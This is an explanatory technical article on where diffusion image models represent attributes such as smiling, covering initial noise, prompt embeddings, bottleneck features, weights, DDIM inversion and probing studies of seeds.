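# Where diffusion models represent semantic attributes: initial noise, prompt embeddings, bottleneck features and weights

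## How a diffusion model makes an image and where it can be changed

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used families of text-to-image systems, both work this way. Companies are still developing the technique. Black Forest Labs reports in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) that the newest FLUX makes a one-megapixel picture in 3 seconds.

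Semantic attributes are nameable properties of a picture, such as whether a person smiles, how old they look or what style the picture has. Users of diffusion models often want to change one attribute and keep the rest of the picture the same. Researchers have found ways to do this at four places: the initial noise, the numerical encoding of the prompt, the network's activations as it runs, and its weights. It is harder to determine whether the attribute is represented in any of these places.

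In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading design for image generators before about 2020, one vector determines nearly the whole picture, so that vector was the obvious place to look for semantic attributes. Schaerf (2025) argues in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* that diffusion models have no such place, because different layers each contribute part of the image.

### Adding noise and taking it away

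Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training method in the form that most later work on U-Net models uses. Take a training image x_0 and an array n of the same size, filled with random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. Then mix the two:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · n

This is the forward process. The number a_t lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the step t rises, so a higher t means a noisier image. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their schedule only about 0.6% of the image's original amplitude survives at the last step, and x_T (the array at that step) is for practical purposes pure noise. (They write the same quantity as alpha with a bar over it, and other papers drop the bar.)

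The network receives x_t and the step number t, and outputs an estimate of the noise n. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise over many images and steps, using the same weights for all steps. If the training images have no captions, the network receives no labels for attributes such as smiling or age, so anything it learns about them comes from learning to predict noise.

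To make a new image, the sampler draws a fresh x_T, the initial noise, and works down from step T to step 0. (Users usually call it the seed, after the integer from which software generates the array.) Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced the sampler that most of the research on attributes relies on, known as DDIM. Write e_t for the network's estimate of the noise at step t. One DDIM step then has two terms, here in the notation of Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*:

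P_t = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · e_t) / √a_t

D_t = √(1 − a_{t−1}) · e_t

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · P_t + D_t

P_t is the predicted clean image, obtained by solving the mixing equation for x_0 with the estimate e_t in place of the unknown n. D_t is the direction back to x_t. It adds back some of the estimated noise, in the amount that suits the next, slightly cleaner level. If a_t is 0.25 and a_{t−1} is 0.36, the current array is 0.5 parts image and about 0.87 parts noise. The step subtracts 0.87 · e_t, divides by 0.5 to get P_t, and mixes 0.6 parts of P_t with 0.8 parts of e_t.

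The sampler moves only a little way towards the first P_t, because e_t is an estimate and dividing by √a_t magnifies its errors. When a_t is 0.0001, it magnifies them a hundredfold. After the small step, the network predicts again from a less noisy array.

DDIM is deterministic once the initial noise is drawn. The sampler of Ho and colleagues, usually called DDPM, adds a third term, σ_t · z_t, where z_t is fresh Gaussian noise at each step, and shrinks D_t to compensate. Haas and colleagues describe the two samplers as settings of a single parameter, which gives DDIM at 0, where the added noise vanishes, and DDPM at 1. Both can use the same trained network because, as Song and colleagues observed, the training objective depends only on how each x_t relates to x_0, not on how successive steps relate to each other. For the same reason, DDIM can skip most of the steps, which made it 10 to 50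 times faster than DDPM.

How far an image's attributes can be traced to its initial noise depends on the sampler. With DDIM, the same initial noise always gives the same image if the weights, step schedule and prompt are fixed. Song and colleagues found that changing the number of steps still leaves the high-level features similar. With DDPM, the same initial noise gives a different image on every run, and *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that nobody can determine which x_T a finished image came from. DDIM inversion approximately reverses the deterministic sampler to recover an initial noise for a given photograph.

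### One prompt through the network

Stable Diffusion, the best-studied text-to-image model, uses a U-Net as its denoising network. Newer systems increasingly use transformers (*SHIFT*, 2026), but much of the work on attributes was done on U-Nets.

A text encoder splits a prompt such as "a woman in a red coat" into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector. The resulting list of vectors is the prompt embedding. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the encoder has 123 million parameters and the U-Net about 860 million.

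Meanwhile the sampler draws the initial noise. To save computation, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) ran the whole diffusion process on compressed images instead of pixels in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the basis of Stable Diffusion. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a smaller array and expands it again. The formulas above still hold, with x_t now a noisy compressed image.

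At each step, x_t enters the U-Net, whose first half shrinks the grid of features stage by stage and whose second half enlarges it. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) lists Stable Diffusion's attention layers at grids 64, 32, 16 and 8 positions wide. The narrowest point is the bottleneck, and its activations at step t are the bottleneck features h_t. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) named the space of these features "h-space" in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*. Skip connections carry features from each stage of the shrinking half directly to the matching stage of the enlarging half. Because much of the information bypasses h_t, it does not determine the image by itself, as Haas and colleagues stress.

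The step number and the text enter the U-Net by separate routes. *Generative Models* (2026) describes how blocks throughout the network add an encoding of the step number to their features, while the text comes in through cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues define cross-attention as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, the queries, comes from the image features, K and V, the keys and values, come from the prompt embedding, and d is a scaling constant. Each position in the image grid has a query. The layer compares it with the key of every token, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and gives the position the correspondingly weighted sum of the values. A position where the coat is forming can in this way take most of its text input from "red" and "coat". Editing a token's vector therefore has two effects at once, because the same vector supplies the key, which governs where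 in the picture the token has influence, and the value, which governs what it contributes there.

Most systems also strengthen the prompt with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the prompt is sometimes missing, at random, so that one network comes to predict noise both with and without it. During generation the network runs twice per step, and the sampler combines the results:

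guided estimate = (1 + w) · e(x_t, prompt) − w · e(x_t, no prompt)

When the guidance weight w is above zero, the estimate moves past the prompted prediction, farther from the unprompted one. Ho and Salimans found that raising w improves the quality of individual images but reduces the variety among them.

Guidance also complicates comparisons between editing methods. If an edit to the prompt embedding shifts only the prompted prediction, the formula multiplies that shift by 1 + w. If an edit to the activations shifts both predictions equally, the shift keeps its original size. With w at 6.5, the prompt edit therefore has 7.5 times the effect of an activation edit that causes the same shift, so the raw strength of an edit is a poor measure of how much the edited location matters.

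After the last step the decoder half of the autoencoder expands the clean array into pixels, and the picture is done.

Diffusion transformers such as FLUX.1 have no bottleneck. The network treats the compressed image as a sequence of tokens and passes image and text tokens together through a stack of transformer blocks, where joint attention mixes them (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025, *FLUX.1 Kontext*). FLUX.1 also blends image and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · n, with t running from 0 to 1, and predicts the difference n − x_0 instead of the noise alone.

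### The four places

| Place | What it is | When it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Initial noise | The random array x_T | With every new draw |
| Prompt embedding | One vector per token | With the prompt, but not with the noise |
| Bottleneck features | The activations h_t at each denoising step | With the noise, the prompt and the step |
| Weights | The network's trained parameters | Never, unless someone retrains or edits the model |

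"Where is the smile?" means something different in each row. For the initial noise, the question is which draws lead to smiling faces. For the prompt embedding, it is what the text contributes. If the prompt just says "a woman" and half of the resulting women smile, the difference cannot come from the embedding, because it was identical every time. For the bottleneck features, the question is what the network has computed about this particular picture by this particular step. The weights are the same for a smiling face and a frowning one, so they don't contain any particular picture's smile, but they can hold the general capacity to turn noise and text into smiles.

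These places are also not independent. Under DDIM, the initial noise, prompt embedding and weights together determine every activation at every step. The network computes the bottleneck features from the noise, so a smile found in those features may also be found in the noise.

Researchers use a few tools at all of these places. A *probe* is a small predictor trained to recover an attribute from noise, an embedding or an activation, then scored on examples it has not seen. An *intervention* deliberately changes one part of the system, with the rest held fixed, to see how the image changes. Many interventions add a vector v, called a *direction*, multiplied by a scale s that should control how much one attribute changes. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution about straight directions. In FLUX.1, intermediate stages of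 an attribute, such as wavy hair between straight and coily, tended to lie off the line between the two ends.

The usual way to change the weights is *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). It adds the product of two thin matrices, scaled by s, to a weight matrix W, giving W + s · BA, and trains only B and A. If W is 1,000 × 1,000, B is 1,000 × 4 and A is 4 × 1,000, LoRA trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Concept Sliders, for example, are LoRAs that each adjust one attribute.

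### Four senses of "represented"

Papers often report that a model "represents" an attribute somewhere, which can mean at least four things. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

An attribute is *readable* at a place if a probe can predict it from the values there. This is the easiest sense to test, but it establishes the least, because a probe may use information that the model itself never uses. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises this concern about a language model trained on the board game Othello. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared probes with interventions on a language-reasoning task and found the interventions far more selective, with only a few locations holding the information in a way that affected the output.

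An attribute is *controllable* at a place if a change there changes the attribute, ideally without disturbing the rest of the image. Controllability may be all that matters to someone editing pictures, but it is imperfect evidence about the model, because a large change can work by forcing the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary generation.

An attribute is *causally used* at a place if the model draws on the information there in normal operation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a test, which is to remove the information and see whether performance on the task suffers. For a diffusion model, one would start with a generation that would normally produce a smile, erase the information about the smile at that place, and check whether the smile disappears. The erasure has to be precise. *A Philosophical Introduction to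 Language Models* (2024) notes that single neurons often carry information about several concepts, so removing one can destroy more than the intended target.

An attribute is *stored* in the parameters that hold the knowledge of it before any prompt or noise is supplied. Of the four places, only the weights can store an attribute, though some of the knowledge may be in the text encoder's weights. A LoRA that produces smiles doesn't establish where the original model stored them, because training may have created a new way to produce smiles instead of using the existing one. Stronger evidence would be that damaging a few particular weights removes smiles across many prompts and noises but leaves other attributes unchanged.

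The difference between these senses is clearest at the initial noise. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, prove that with DDIM and a fixed model, the initial noise x_T determines the image and the image determines the attribute, so knowing x_T leaves no uncertainty about the attribute. They then tested how much of this information a probe could recover. They generated 170,000 images with a model of celebrity faces, labeled them with a classifier, and trained a probe to predict from the initial noise alone whether the finished face would smile. On a balanced test set, where guessing gives 50%, the probe was right 60.87% of the time and removed less than 4% of the uncertainty.

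This happens because the noise becomes a face through a hundred denoising steps, and their combined function is very hard to learn from examples. Similarly, an encrypted file completely determines the message, but a casual reader can learn almost nothing from it. The probe's design is probably not to blame, since Chen and colleagues chose a kind of network that classifies finished images well. A larger probe or more training data might still do better, and Chen and colleagues state explicitly that their measure is relative to the probe.

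So the smile is causally used at the initial noise, because a different draw can give a different expression with everything else fixed. It is at least crudely controllable there, because a user can keep drawing until a face smiles. It is barely readable by this probe, and it is not stored there, because the noise is a set of random numbers drawn before the network runs. With a stochastic sampler, the initial noise would not determine the smile on its own, because the fresh noise at later steps also affects the face.

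## How the initial noise fixes the image, and DDIM inversion

The function DDIM uses to turn initial noise into an output has an exact formula when each data point is a single number, though for photographs it is far too complicated to write down. The formula shows how the same noise can give a smiling face under one prompt and a neutral face under another.

### The map in one dimension

In *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, Yang Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) derived the probability flow ODE (ordinary differential equation), which a deterministic sampler follows as its steps become infinitely small. The ODE carries each initial noise along a smooth path to a data point. At every noise level, the points on these paths have the same distribution as training data with that much noise added, so they start out distributed like a Gaussian and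 end up distributed like the data.

On a number line two paths can never cross, because the equation allows only one path through each point at each moment. A path therefore keeps the same share of the other paths to its left all the way down. *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations* (2026) proves this as a lemma, and the map follows directly:

x_0 = F⁻¹(Φ(x_T))

Φ(x_T) is the share of standard Gaussian draws that fall below x_T, and F⁻¹ returns the data value with the same share of the data below it. For example, a noise value at the 16th percentile becomes the data value at the 16th percentile.

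Suppose each "image" is one number for the curve of a mouth. In the training data, 30% of the numbers are close to −2 (neutral faces) and 70% are close to +2 (smiles). Since 30% of Gaussian draws fall below −0.524, every noise value below −0.524 becomes a neutral face and every value above it becomes a smile. If we add the prompt "a cheerful person", and only 10% of the faces matching it are neutral, the threshold moves to −1.282, because 10% of Gaussian draws fall below that value.

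| Noise | Share of draws below it | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 6.7% | Neutral | Neutral |
| −1.0 | 15.9% | Neutral | Smile |
| −0.6 | 27.4% | Neutral | Smile |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | Smile | Smile |

The noise of −1.0 moves from the middle of the neutral group to the faintest 7% of the smiles. One draw in five lies between the two thresholds and also changes from neutral to smiling. So −1.0 is not inherently a neutral noise or a smiling noise, because the noise gives a face its rank, while the prompt and weights determine what a face of that rank looks like.

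The map also magnifies some differences between noises and shrinks others. Noises of −0.53 and −0.52 end up about four units apart, while −3 and −0.6 both end up close to −2. *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a bound, for any number of dimensions, on how much the map can magnify a small difference. The bound is larger when the groups in the data are narrower or farther apart.

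### Different models, nearly the same picture

The one-dimensional formula depends only on the noise and the data distribution, not on the network's design or the noise schedule. *Unified Continuous Generative Models* (2025) illustrates this with data in two groups. Two different schedules sent the same noises along differently curved paths to the same data points.

Images have many dimensions, so they have no left-to-right order for the map from noise to preserve. Rotating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so a model that rotated each noise array before using it would produce the same distribution of images, but each image would come from a different array. Matching the data distribution therefore doesn't determine which noise array produces which image.

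Diffusion training determines which image each initial noise produces. The noise estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of all the noises that could have led to x_t, and this average depends only on the data and the schedule. Two networks that come close to this average will therefore send the same initial noise along nearly the same path.

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether different models turn the same noise into the same image. They gave two models the same 10,000 noises, used deterministic samplers, and compared each pair of images with a network built to detect copied pictures. Their reproducibility score is the share of image pairs whose similarity exceeds 0.6. They compared seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The models included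 U-Nets and a transformer, with different training methods and samplers, and even the least similar pair of models scored about 0.7. In another test, they generated 50,000 images with one model and trained a new model on those images alone. The two models scored 0.80.

High scores appeared under two conditions. The first was when the training set was small for the size of the network and the models reproduced training images, which Zhang and colleagues call the memorization regime. The best possible noise estimate for a finite set of images has an exact formula, and in this regime the trained networks generated nearly the same images as the formula did. With more training data the score fell, then rose again once the models began to produce new images. Agreement between models' outputs is more informative in this generalization regime, because it can't be explained by the models copying the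 same training images.

GANs and variational autoencoders (VAEs), an older kind of generator that also turns random vectors into images, showed no such agreement. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that these models capture the data distribution less well, but it need not be one. GAN training rewards realistic output without specifying which noise should produce which picture, so two perfect GANs could still produce different pictures from every noise vector.

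Different models trained with class labels produced similar images when given the same noise and the same label. A model without labels matched a labeled one only when the image it generated from that noise already belonged to the requested class. For example, if the noise produces an airplane without a label, adding the label "airplane" leaves the image roughly the same, but a different label changes it.

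The agreement is much weaker in Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues ran four early versions on 1,000 noises with the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.4. Versions 1.3 and 1.4, which were trained on the same images and started from the same earlier version, scored 0.63. The scores among versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 were all below 0.21, although 1.2 continued the training of 1.1, and 1.3 that of 1.2. Scores were close to zero for different noises with the same prompt, so the noise still strongly affected the image within each version. But a seed that gives a good composition in one version may well give a different one in the next.

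Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, split 60,000 small face photographs into two non-overlapping halves and trained models on each. Models trained on different halves still produced similar faces from the same noise. A far simpler predictor that used only the mean and covariance of the training images accounted for much of this agreement, and models agreed much less when the two halves differed in these statistics. Across individual noises, however, closeness to the simple predictor correlated only weakly with agreement between the models (0.244), so the deep networks must share more than mean and covariance.

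*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) found that two U-Nets trained on separate sets of 100,000 celebrity faces produced similar results when they started from heavy noise, but diverged when they denoised the same lightly noised photographs. The noise thus fixes the broad structure of a face in much the same way across models, while the final detail depends more on the particular network.

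### Is the map the shortest way from noise to images?

If well-trained models share a map, it may be close to the optimal transport map, which rearranges a Gaussian into the data distribution while moving points by the smallest average squared distance. On a number line, this is the order-preserving map of the worked example. In *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport*, Khrulkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues (2022) conjectured that the diffusion map is also optimal, or very nearly so, in many dimensions.

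They proved it for Gaussian data. If the data have mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the map is

x_0 = m + Σ^(1/2) · x_T

The map stretches the noise along directions in which the data vary a lot and shrinks it along directions in which they vary little. Photographs vary most in broad areas of light and dark, so the map turns a slight imbalance across the noise array into a large feature of the picture and shrinks most of the noise's pixel-level detail. The map also corresponds to the simple predictor of Wang and colleagues, so it is a reasonable first approximation of what real models do.

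For other distributions, their evidence was numerical. They generated 100 random distributions in each of two, three and seven dimensions, sent sample points through the diffusion map, and computed the pairing of starting points and end points with the lowest transport cost. The diffusion map's transport cost exceeded this minimum by less than one part in 100 trillion, which is rounding error.

When separate image models for cats, dogs and wild animals started from the same noise, pose and texture mostly carried over from one animal to another. Gender, hairstyle and mustaches often carried over between a model of face photographs and a model of painted portraits. Given different ImageNet labels, a single model turned the same noise into a rooster or a pizza with matching textures. BigGAN, a GAN with the same kind of labels, did not show this alignment.

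Lavenant and Santambrogio (2022), in *The flow map of the Fokker-Planck equation does not provide optimal transport*, proved that the general conjecture is false. They used Brenier's theorem that a smooth map is optimal only if its matrix of partial derivatives is symmetric at every point. Suppose the conjecture held for a distribution and every noisier version of it. Differentiating the symmetry condition in time then shows that the map's matrix of partial derivatives must commute with the matrix of second derivatives of the log density, meaning that their product is the same in either order. Lavenant and Santambrogio bent a two-dimensional Gaussian very slightly so that the two matrices do not commute at the origin. The conjecture must therefore fail for that distribution or one of its noisier versions. Tanana (2017), in *Comparison of transport map generated by heat flow interpolation*,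 had earlier found a similar difference between a closely related map and the optimal one.

Khrulkov and colleagues replied that the proof establishes a difference at only one point, and that their numerical test found no difference for the counterexample either. The first part of the reply is weak, because the matrices vary smoothly and a mismatch at one point extends to the points around it. The numerical test would also have trouble detecting a small difference, because it only checks whether the map pairs a finite set of points optimally, and a slightly suboptimal map can still do that. Their test on 500 real images per animal class, in a space with 196,608 dimensions, has the same limitation.

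Lavenant and Santambrogio accept that the map may be almost optimal, but leave it to others to measure how far it falls short. Approximate optimality is enough to explain the matching roosters and pizzas. Because optimality here is defined by the distance between pixel values, images generated from the same noise should be most similar in layout, color and texture. Attributes such as gender may carry over because they affect the layout of a portrait.

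### When the sampler keeps adding noise

All of this holds for deterministic samplers. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) tested a stochastic sampler, which adds fresh noise at each of 250 steps. They trained two small U-Nets, each on 100,000 celebrity faces, and varied the model, the starting noise and the sequence of injected noises separately. They compared the finished faces using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical arrays and about 0 for unrelated ones.

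| What the two runs shared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Injected noise | 0.91 |
| Injected noise and starting noise | 0.93 |
| Injected noise, with different starting noise | 0.89 |
| No injected noise | 0.02 |

The starting noise made almost no difference. Two runs that started from unrelated noise became nearly identical after about 20 steps if they received the same injected noise, even when they ran on different models.

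This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that the starting noise decided nearly everything, but they used only deterministic samplers, where the starting noise is the only random input. They note in a footnote that stochastic samplers can also give reproducible images if the models receive the same noise throughout. The two studies agree that similar models turn the same random numbers into similar pictures, though those numbers enter at different points.

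The formulas show why a stochastic sampler's output depends little on its initial noise. In the earliest steps the array is almost pure noise, and the network's prediction is close to an average face whatever the array contains. Emmerling and colleagues saw such average faces for roughly the first 50 steps, even in runs that shared no injected noise. Because the prediction is nearly the same in any two runs, the difference between their arrays changes mainly through the factor by which each step multiplies the current array. With the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, the first 200 DDPM steps shrink that difference to about 16% of its original size and add fresh noise in its place, while the corresponding DDIM steps preserve 99.9% of it.

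Emmerling and colleagues also replaced the injected noise in one fifth of the steps at a time. Changes in the middle altered the face most, and changes in the first or last fifth altered it least. By the middle of the process, the general form of a face exists, but its identity is not yet fixed. They repeated the main comparison with the standard DDPM sampler, using two models trained on 500 butterfly pictures each. Shared injected noise again produced matching images. The pattern over time was less clear, and these models were already sensitive to changes in the first fifth. They attribute this early sensitivity to the small training set.

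The seed, an integer that the user types, usually determines both the initial noise x_T and the noises injected during sampling. Fixing the seed can therefore reproduce an image exactly under DDPM, even though x_T itself has little effect on the image.

### Running DDIM backwards

To find a noise for an existing photograph, DDIM inversion solves the DDIM step for the noisier array:

x_t = √(a_t / a_{t−1}) · x_{t−1} + (√(1 − a_t) − √(a_t (1 − a_{t−1}) / a_{t−1})) · e(x_t, t)

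If a_t is 0.25 and a_{t−1} is 0.36, this becomes x_t = 0.83 · x_{t−1} + 0.20 · e(x_t, t). The step shrinks the current array slightly and adds some of the predicted noise.

The difficulty is that e(x_t, t) is the network's estimate for x_t, the very array that the formula is supposed to find. The usual solution, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, is to give the network the array that is already known and assume that the estimate would be about the same:

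e(x_t, t) ≈ e(x_{t−1}, t)

The whole procedure is then short:

1. Take the photograph as x_0, after compressing it if the model works on compressed images.
2. Run the network on the current array x_{t−1}, with the step number t, to get a noise estimate.
3. Put the estimate into the formula to get x_t.
4. Repeat until t reaches T.

If the estimate is wrong by some amount, the example step adds 0.20 times that amount to x_t, and the next step starts from this inaccurate x_t. The error depends on how far apart x_{t−1} and x_t are, so it grows when the sampler takes fewer, larger steps, and classifier-free guidance increases it further.

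### Traces of the picture in the inverted noise

Perfect inversion of a generated image would return the noise the image came from. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) tested this by generating images from known noises and inverting them. They averaged the 20 strongest correlations within patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Neighboring values in true Gaussian noise are independent, so this average is only 0.039, which reflects chance correlations. The average for inverted noise varied widely between models. It was 0.498 for DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that works on pixels, but 0.045, close to the value for true noise, for a face model that works on compressed images.

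The errors concentrate in smooth parts of the image, such as sky, sea and plain walls. True noise has a standard deviation of 1, but in DeepFloyd IF's inverted noise it was 0.72 in textured areas and 0.46 in smooth ones. As a result, the outline of the main object is often visible in what should be pure noise. Staniszewski and colleagues found similar patterns in flow-matching models, which include FLUX.

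To find which inversion steps introduce the most error, they saved the arrays from every step of generating 4,000 images, then started each inversion step from the correct saved array so that errors could not accumulate. For smooth regions, most of the error arose in the first 10% of inversion steps, when the array was still almost a clean picture.

In *SSI-DM*, Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace this to a singularity. Realistic images occupy a very thin region of the space of all possible pixel arrays. The score, which steers the path, is the noise estimate divided by the noise level, with the sign reversed. Near that thin region, it grows without limit as the noise level approaches zero. Inversion starts at these low noise levels, so small errors in the network become large ones in its first steps.

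These leftover traces make inverted noise less useful for tasks such as interpolation, in which a user blends the noises of two images to generate a series of images in between. Staniszewski and colleagues found that blends of true noises gave images of steady quality along the whole path, while blends of inverted noises gave worse and less varied images towards the middle.

Editing also works less well from inverted noise than from the true noise. Staniszewski and colleagues generated images from one prompt, inverted them, and regenerated them with another prompt, then compared the results with images made from the true noise. With DeepFloyd IF, a measure of how well the change in the picture matched the change in the prompt fell from 0.776 with the true noise to 0.676 with the inverted noise, and the edited pictures stayed closer to the originals. With a diffusion transformer, the measure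 fell less, from 0.570 to 0.541.

The traces also complicate tests of whether an attribute can be read from the noise, because a probe trained on inverted noise could succeed by detecting what remains of the finished image. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their smile experiment by using noise sampled before generation.

### Repairs

Most of the damage happens in the first inversion steps, so Staniszewski and colleagues skip them. They mix a small amount of fresh Gaussian noise into the image, using the forward-process formula, and start DDIM inversion from there. With DeepFloyd IF, replacing the first 4% of the steps reduced the correlation from 0.64 to 0.05, the same as for true noise in that test, and left the reconstruction error at 0.07. With the diffusion transformer, the error rose slightly, from 0.05 to 0.07. Replacing 20% of the steps raised it to 0.15, because the added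 noise covered real detail.

They also compared the repair with other methods on 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. Pix2Pix-Zero adjusts the inverted noise to make its statistics closer to Gaussian, ReNoise repeatedly refines each noise estimate, and DPM-Solver is a more accurate numerical method that can also run in reverse.

| Method | Correlation (true noise: 0.08) | Mean reconstruction error | Seconds per image |
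|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 0.16 | 0.03 | 7.2 |
| Pix2Pix-Zero | 0.15 | 0.03 | 22.1 |
| ReNoise, 50 steps | 0.14 | 0.04 | 19.9 |
| Reversed DPM-Solver, second order | 0.09 | 0.06 | 7.1 |
| First 2% of steps replaced | 0.14 | 0.03 | 7.0 |
| First 4% of steps replaced | 0.09 | 0.04 | 6.9 |

Replacing 4% of the steps nearly removes the correlations with little downside, but it helps editing less. Similarity to the old prompt after an edit, which should be low, fell from 35.0 to 33.6, compared with 31.9 for true noise. More than half of the gap remained, so an array can look almost perfectly Gaussian and still bias edits toward the image it came from. The gain was also small in StyleAligned, an editing tool that copies the style of a reference image, where the replacement raised one measure of style similarity from 0.690 to 0.697.

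Min and colleagues use the same basic method and report much larger gains in reconstruction. On 300 bedroom photographs, adding noise up to the 20th of 500 steps reduced the squared reconstruction error from 0.177 to 0.006 and brought the correlations down to the level of true noise. Their baseline was much worse, however. Plain inversion reconstructed the bedrooms badly, with visible color distortion, but already worked fairly well on the generated images that Staniszewski and colleagues used. Min and colleagues also found that adding too much noise makes the reconstruction drift away from the photograph.

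The repair begins with a random draw, so it gives a different noise each time. Min and colleagues found that these noises can be nearly orthogonal, which for arrays of this size means about as different as two independent draws, yet all of them reconstruct almost the same photograph. This is compatible with each noise producing a different image. In the worked example, noises from −3 to −0.6 all ended up close to −2, so a rough measurement of the result could not show which noise had produced it. Similarly, determining a photograph's noise requires knowing every pixel far more precisely than the eye can see or the network can predict.

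## Attributes in the initial noise: prediction and control

The noise behind a generated image is known exactly because the sampler drew it, unlike the noise behind a real photograph, which is hard to recover. Chen and colleagues could therefore test how much of a finished picture a probe can predict before the first denoising step. They studied faces, handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and their smile probe was right 60.87% of the time.

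### Predicting a face from static

The usual measure of how much one thing reveals about another is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is no help here. Since every DDIM state x_t determines the finished image and therefore its attribute Y,

I(x_t; Y) = H(Y)

at every step, where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anything is known. If half of the faces smile, H(Y) is one bit. The measure then gives one bit for the initial noise and one bit for the finished face, although anyone can see the smile in the face and nobody can see it in the noise.

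Chen and colleagues instead measure how much information the probe's guess gives about the attribute, as a share of the entropy H(Y). Their figure of less than 4% for smiling comes from this measure.

They also checked whether the probe was just detecting a faint picture. They mixed fresh noise into finished faces to match the noise level of each DDIM state, then trained the same kind of probe on the results. At the starting level, where only 0.7% of a face's amplitude remains, the probe scored 50.37%, no better than guessing. In predicting whether a face looks male, probes scored 58.93% on the initial noise and about 51% on the noised faces. Probes on the DDIM states scored higher through much of the denoising, by up to 14.4 percentage points for smiling. This makes sense because the remaining steps turn the noise in a DDIM state into the picture, whereas fresh noise only hides it.

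Chen and colleagues ran two controls that address other explanations. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, they shuffled the labels and retrained the probes. The probes often memorized the shuffled labels, averaging 76% accuracy on their training examples, but scored 10.03% on new ones, where guessing gives 10%. Memorization therefore can't explain the success with the true labels. For the digits, the researchers reused the same initial noises with the stochastic DDPM sampler, and accuracy fell to between 9.8% and 10.2%. They did not repeat either control on faces.

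### Clear smiles are easier to predict

Results vary widely between faces around the average of 60.87%. The classifier that labels each finished face also gives it a score, which is far from zero when the face is clearly smiling or clearly neutral and close to zero when the expression is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues grouped the images by how far the score was from zero (five groups for faces, ten for the other datasets) and trained separate probes on each group.

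| Images | Guessing | Noise, highest confidence | Noise, lowest confidence | Finished image, lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, seven attributes | 50% | 74.3–89.2% | 48.9–52.2% | 61.3–86.4% |
| Digits | 10% | 84.2% | 29.2% | 93.8% |
| Clothing | 10% | 81.4% | 43.6% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 47.0% | 18.1% | 41.4% |

The last column partly explains the poor results at low confidence. Even a probe given the finished picture often makes a prediction that differs from the label for these faces, so many of the labels are close to arbitrary.

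Chen and colleagues suggest that the groups come from different regions of the map from noise to images. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that estimation errors matter less in clear cases. In the one-number example of mouths, an obvious smile comes from a noise value far above the threshold, so even a rough estimate gives the right answer, while a small error can change the answer for a doubtful smile, whose value is near the threshold. A probe that estimates the amount of smile equally badly everywhere would therefore still do well on the clear cases. However, this does not explain why the results also depended on the training group when Chen and colleagues trained digit probes on one confidence group and tested them on another.

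The grouping also cannot be used to pick good noises in advance, because an image's confidence is known only after the model has generated it. The successes on the seven face attributes are not independent, since the labels for lipstick and heavy makeup agree on 93.7% of the faces and the labels for lipstick and male are opposite on 93.3%.

A result in the study's appendix suggests that the main probes underestimate how well digits can be identified from the noise. Chen and colleagues applied linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes using only weighted sums of the noise values, to the digit noises. It identified 91.9% of the digits in the highest-confidence group and 65.6% in the lowest, compared with 84.2% and 29.2% for the neural-network probes. They present the linear analysis as a complement to their main tests, and overfitting may account for some of the gap. Still, a linear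 relation would be expected if the map from noise to image is close to the linear map that holds exactly for Gaussian data. A network designed to recognize finished digits detects strokes and loops, which noise lacks, so the choice of probe may matter more than accuracy on finished images would suggest.

### What a seed contributes when there is a prompt

In text-to-image models, the prompt and the noise both shape the picture. One way to isolate the effect of the noise is to leave the prompt empty. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with several models in *The Silent Assistant* and found that the pictures resembled those made from the same noise with a prompt. They were similar in layout, colors and, to some extent, subject. Given the same noise, Stable Diffusion and PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, also produced pictures similar to each other. This is more agreement than Zhang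 and colleagues measured between early versions of Stable Diffusion, but the evidence for it is a set of example images, so it is hard to say how general it is.

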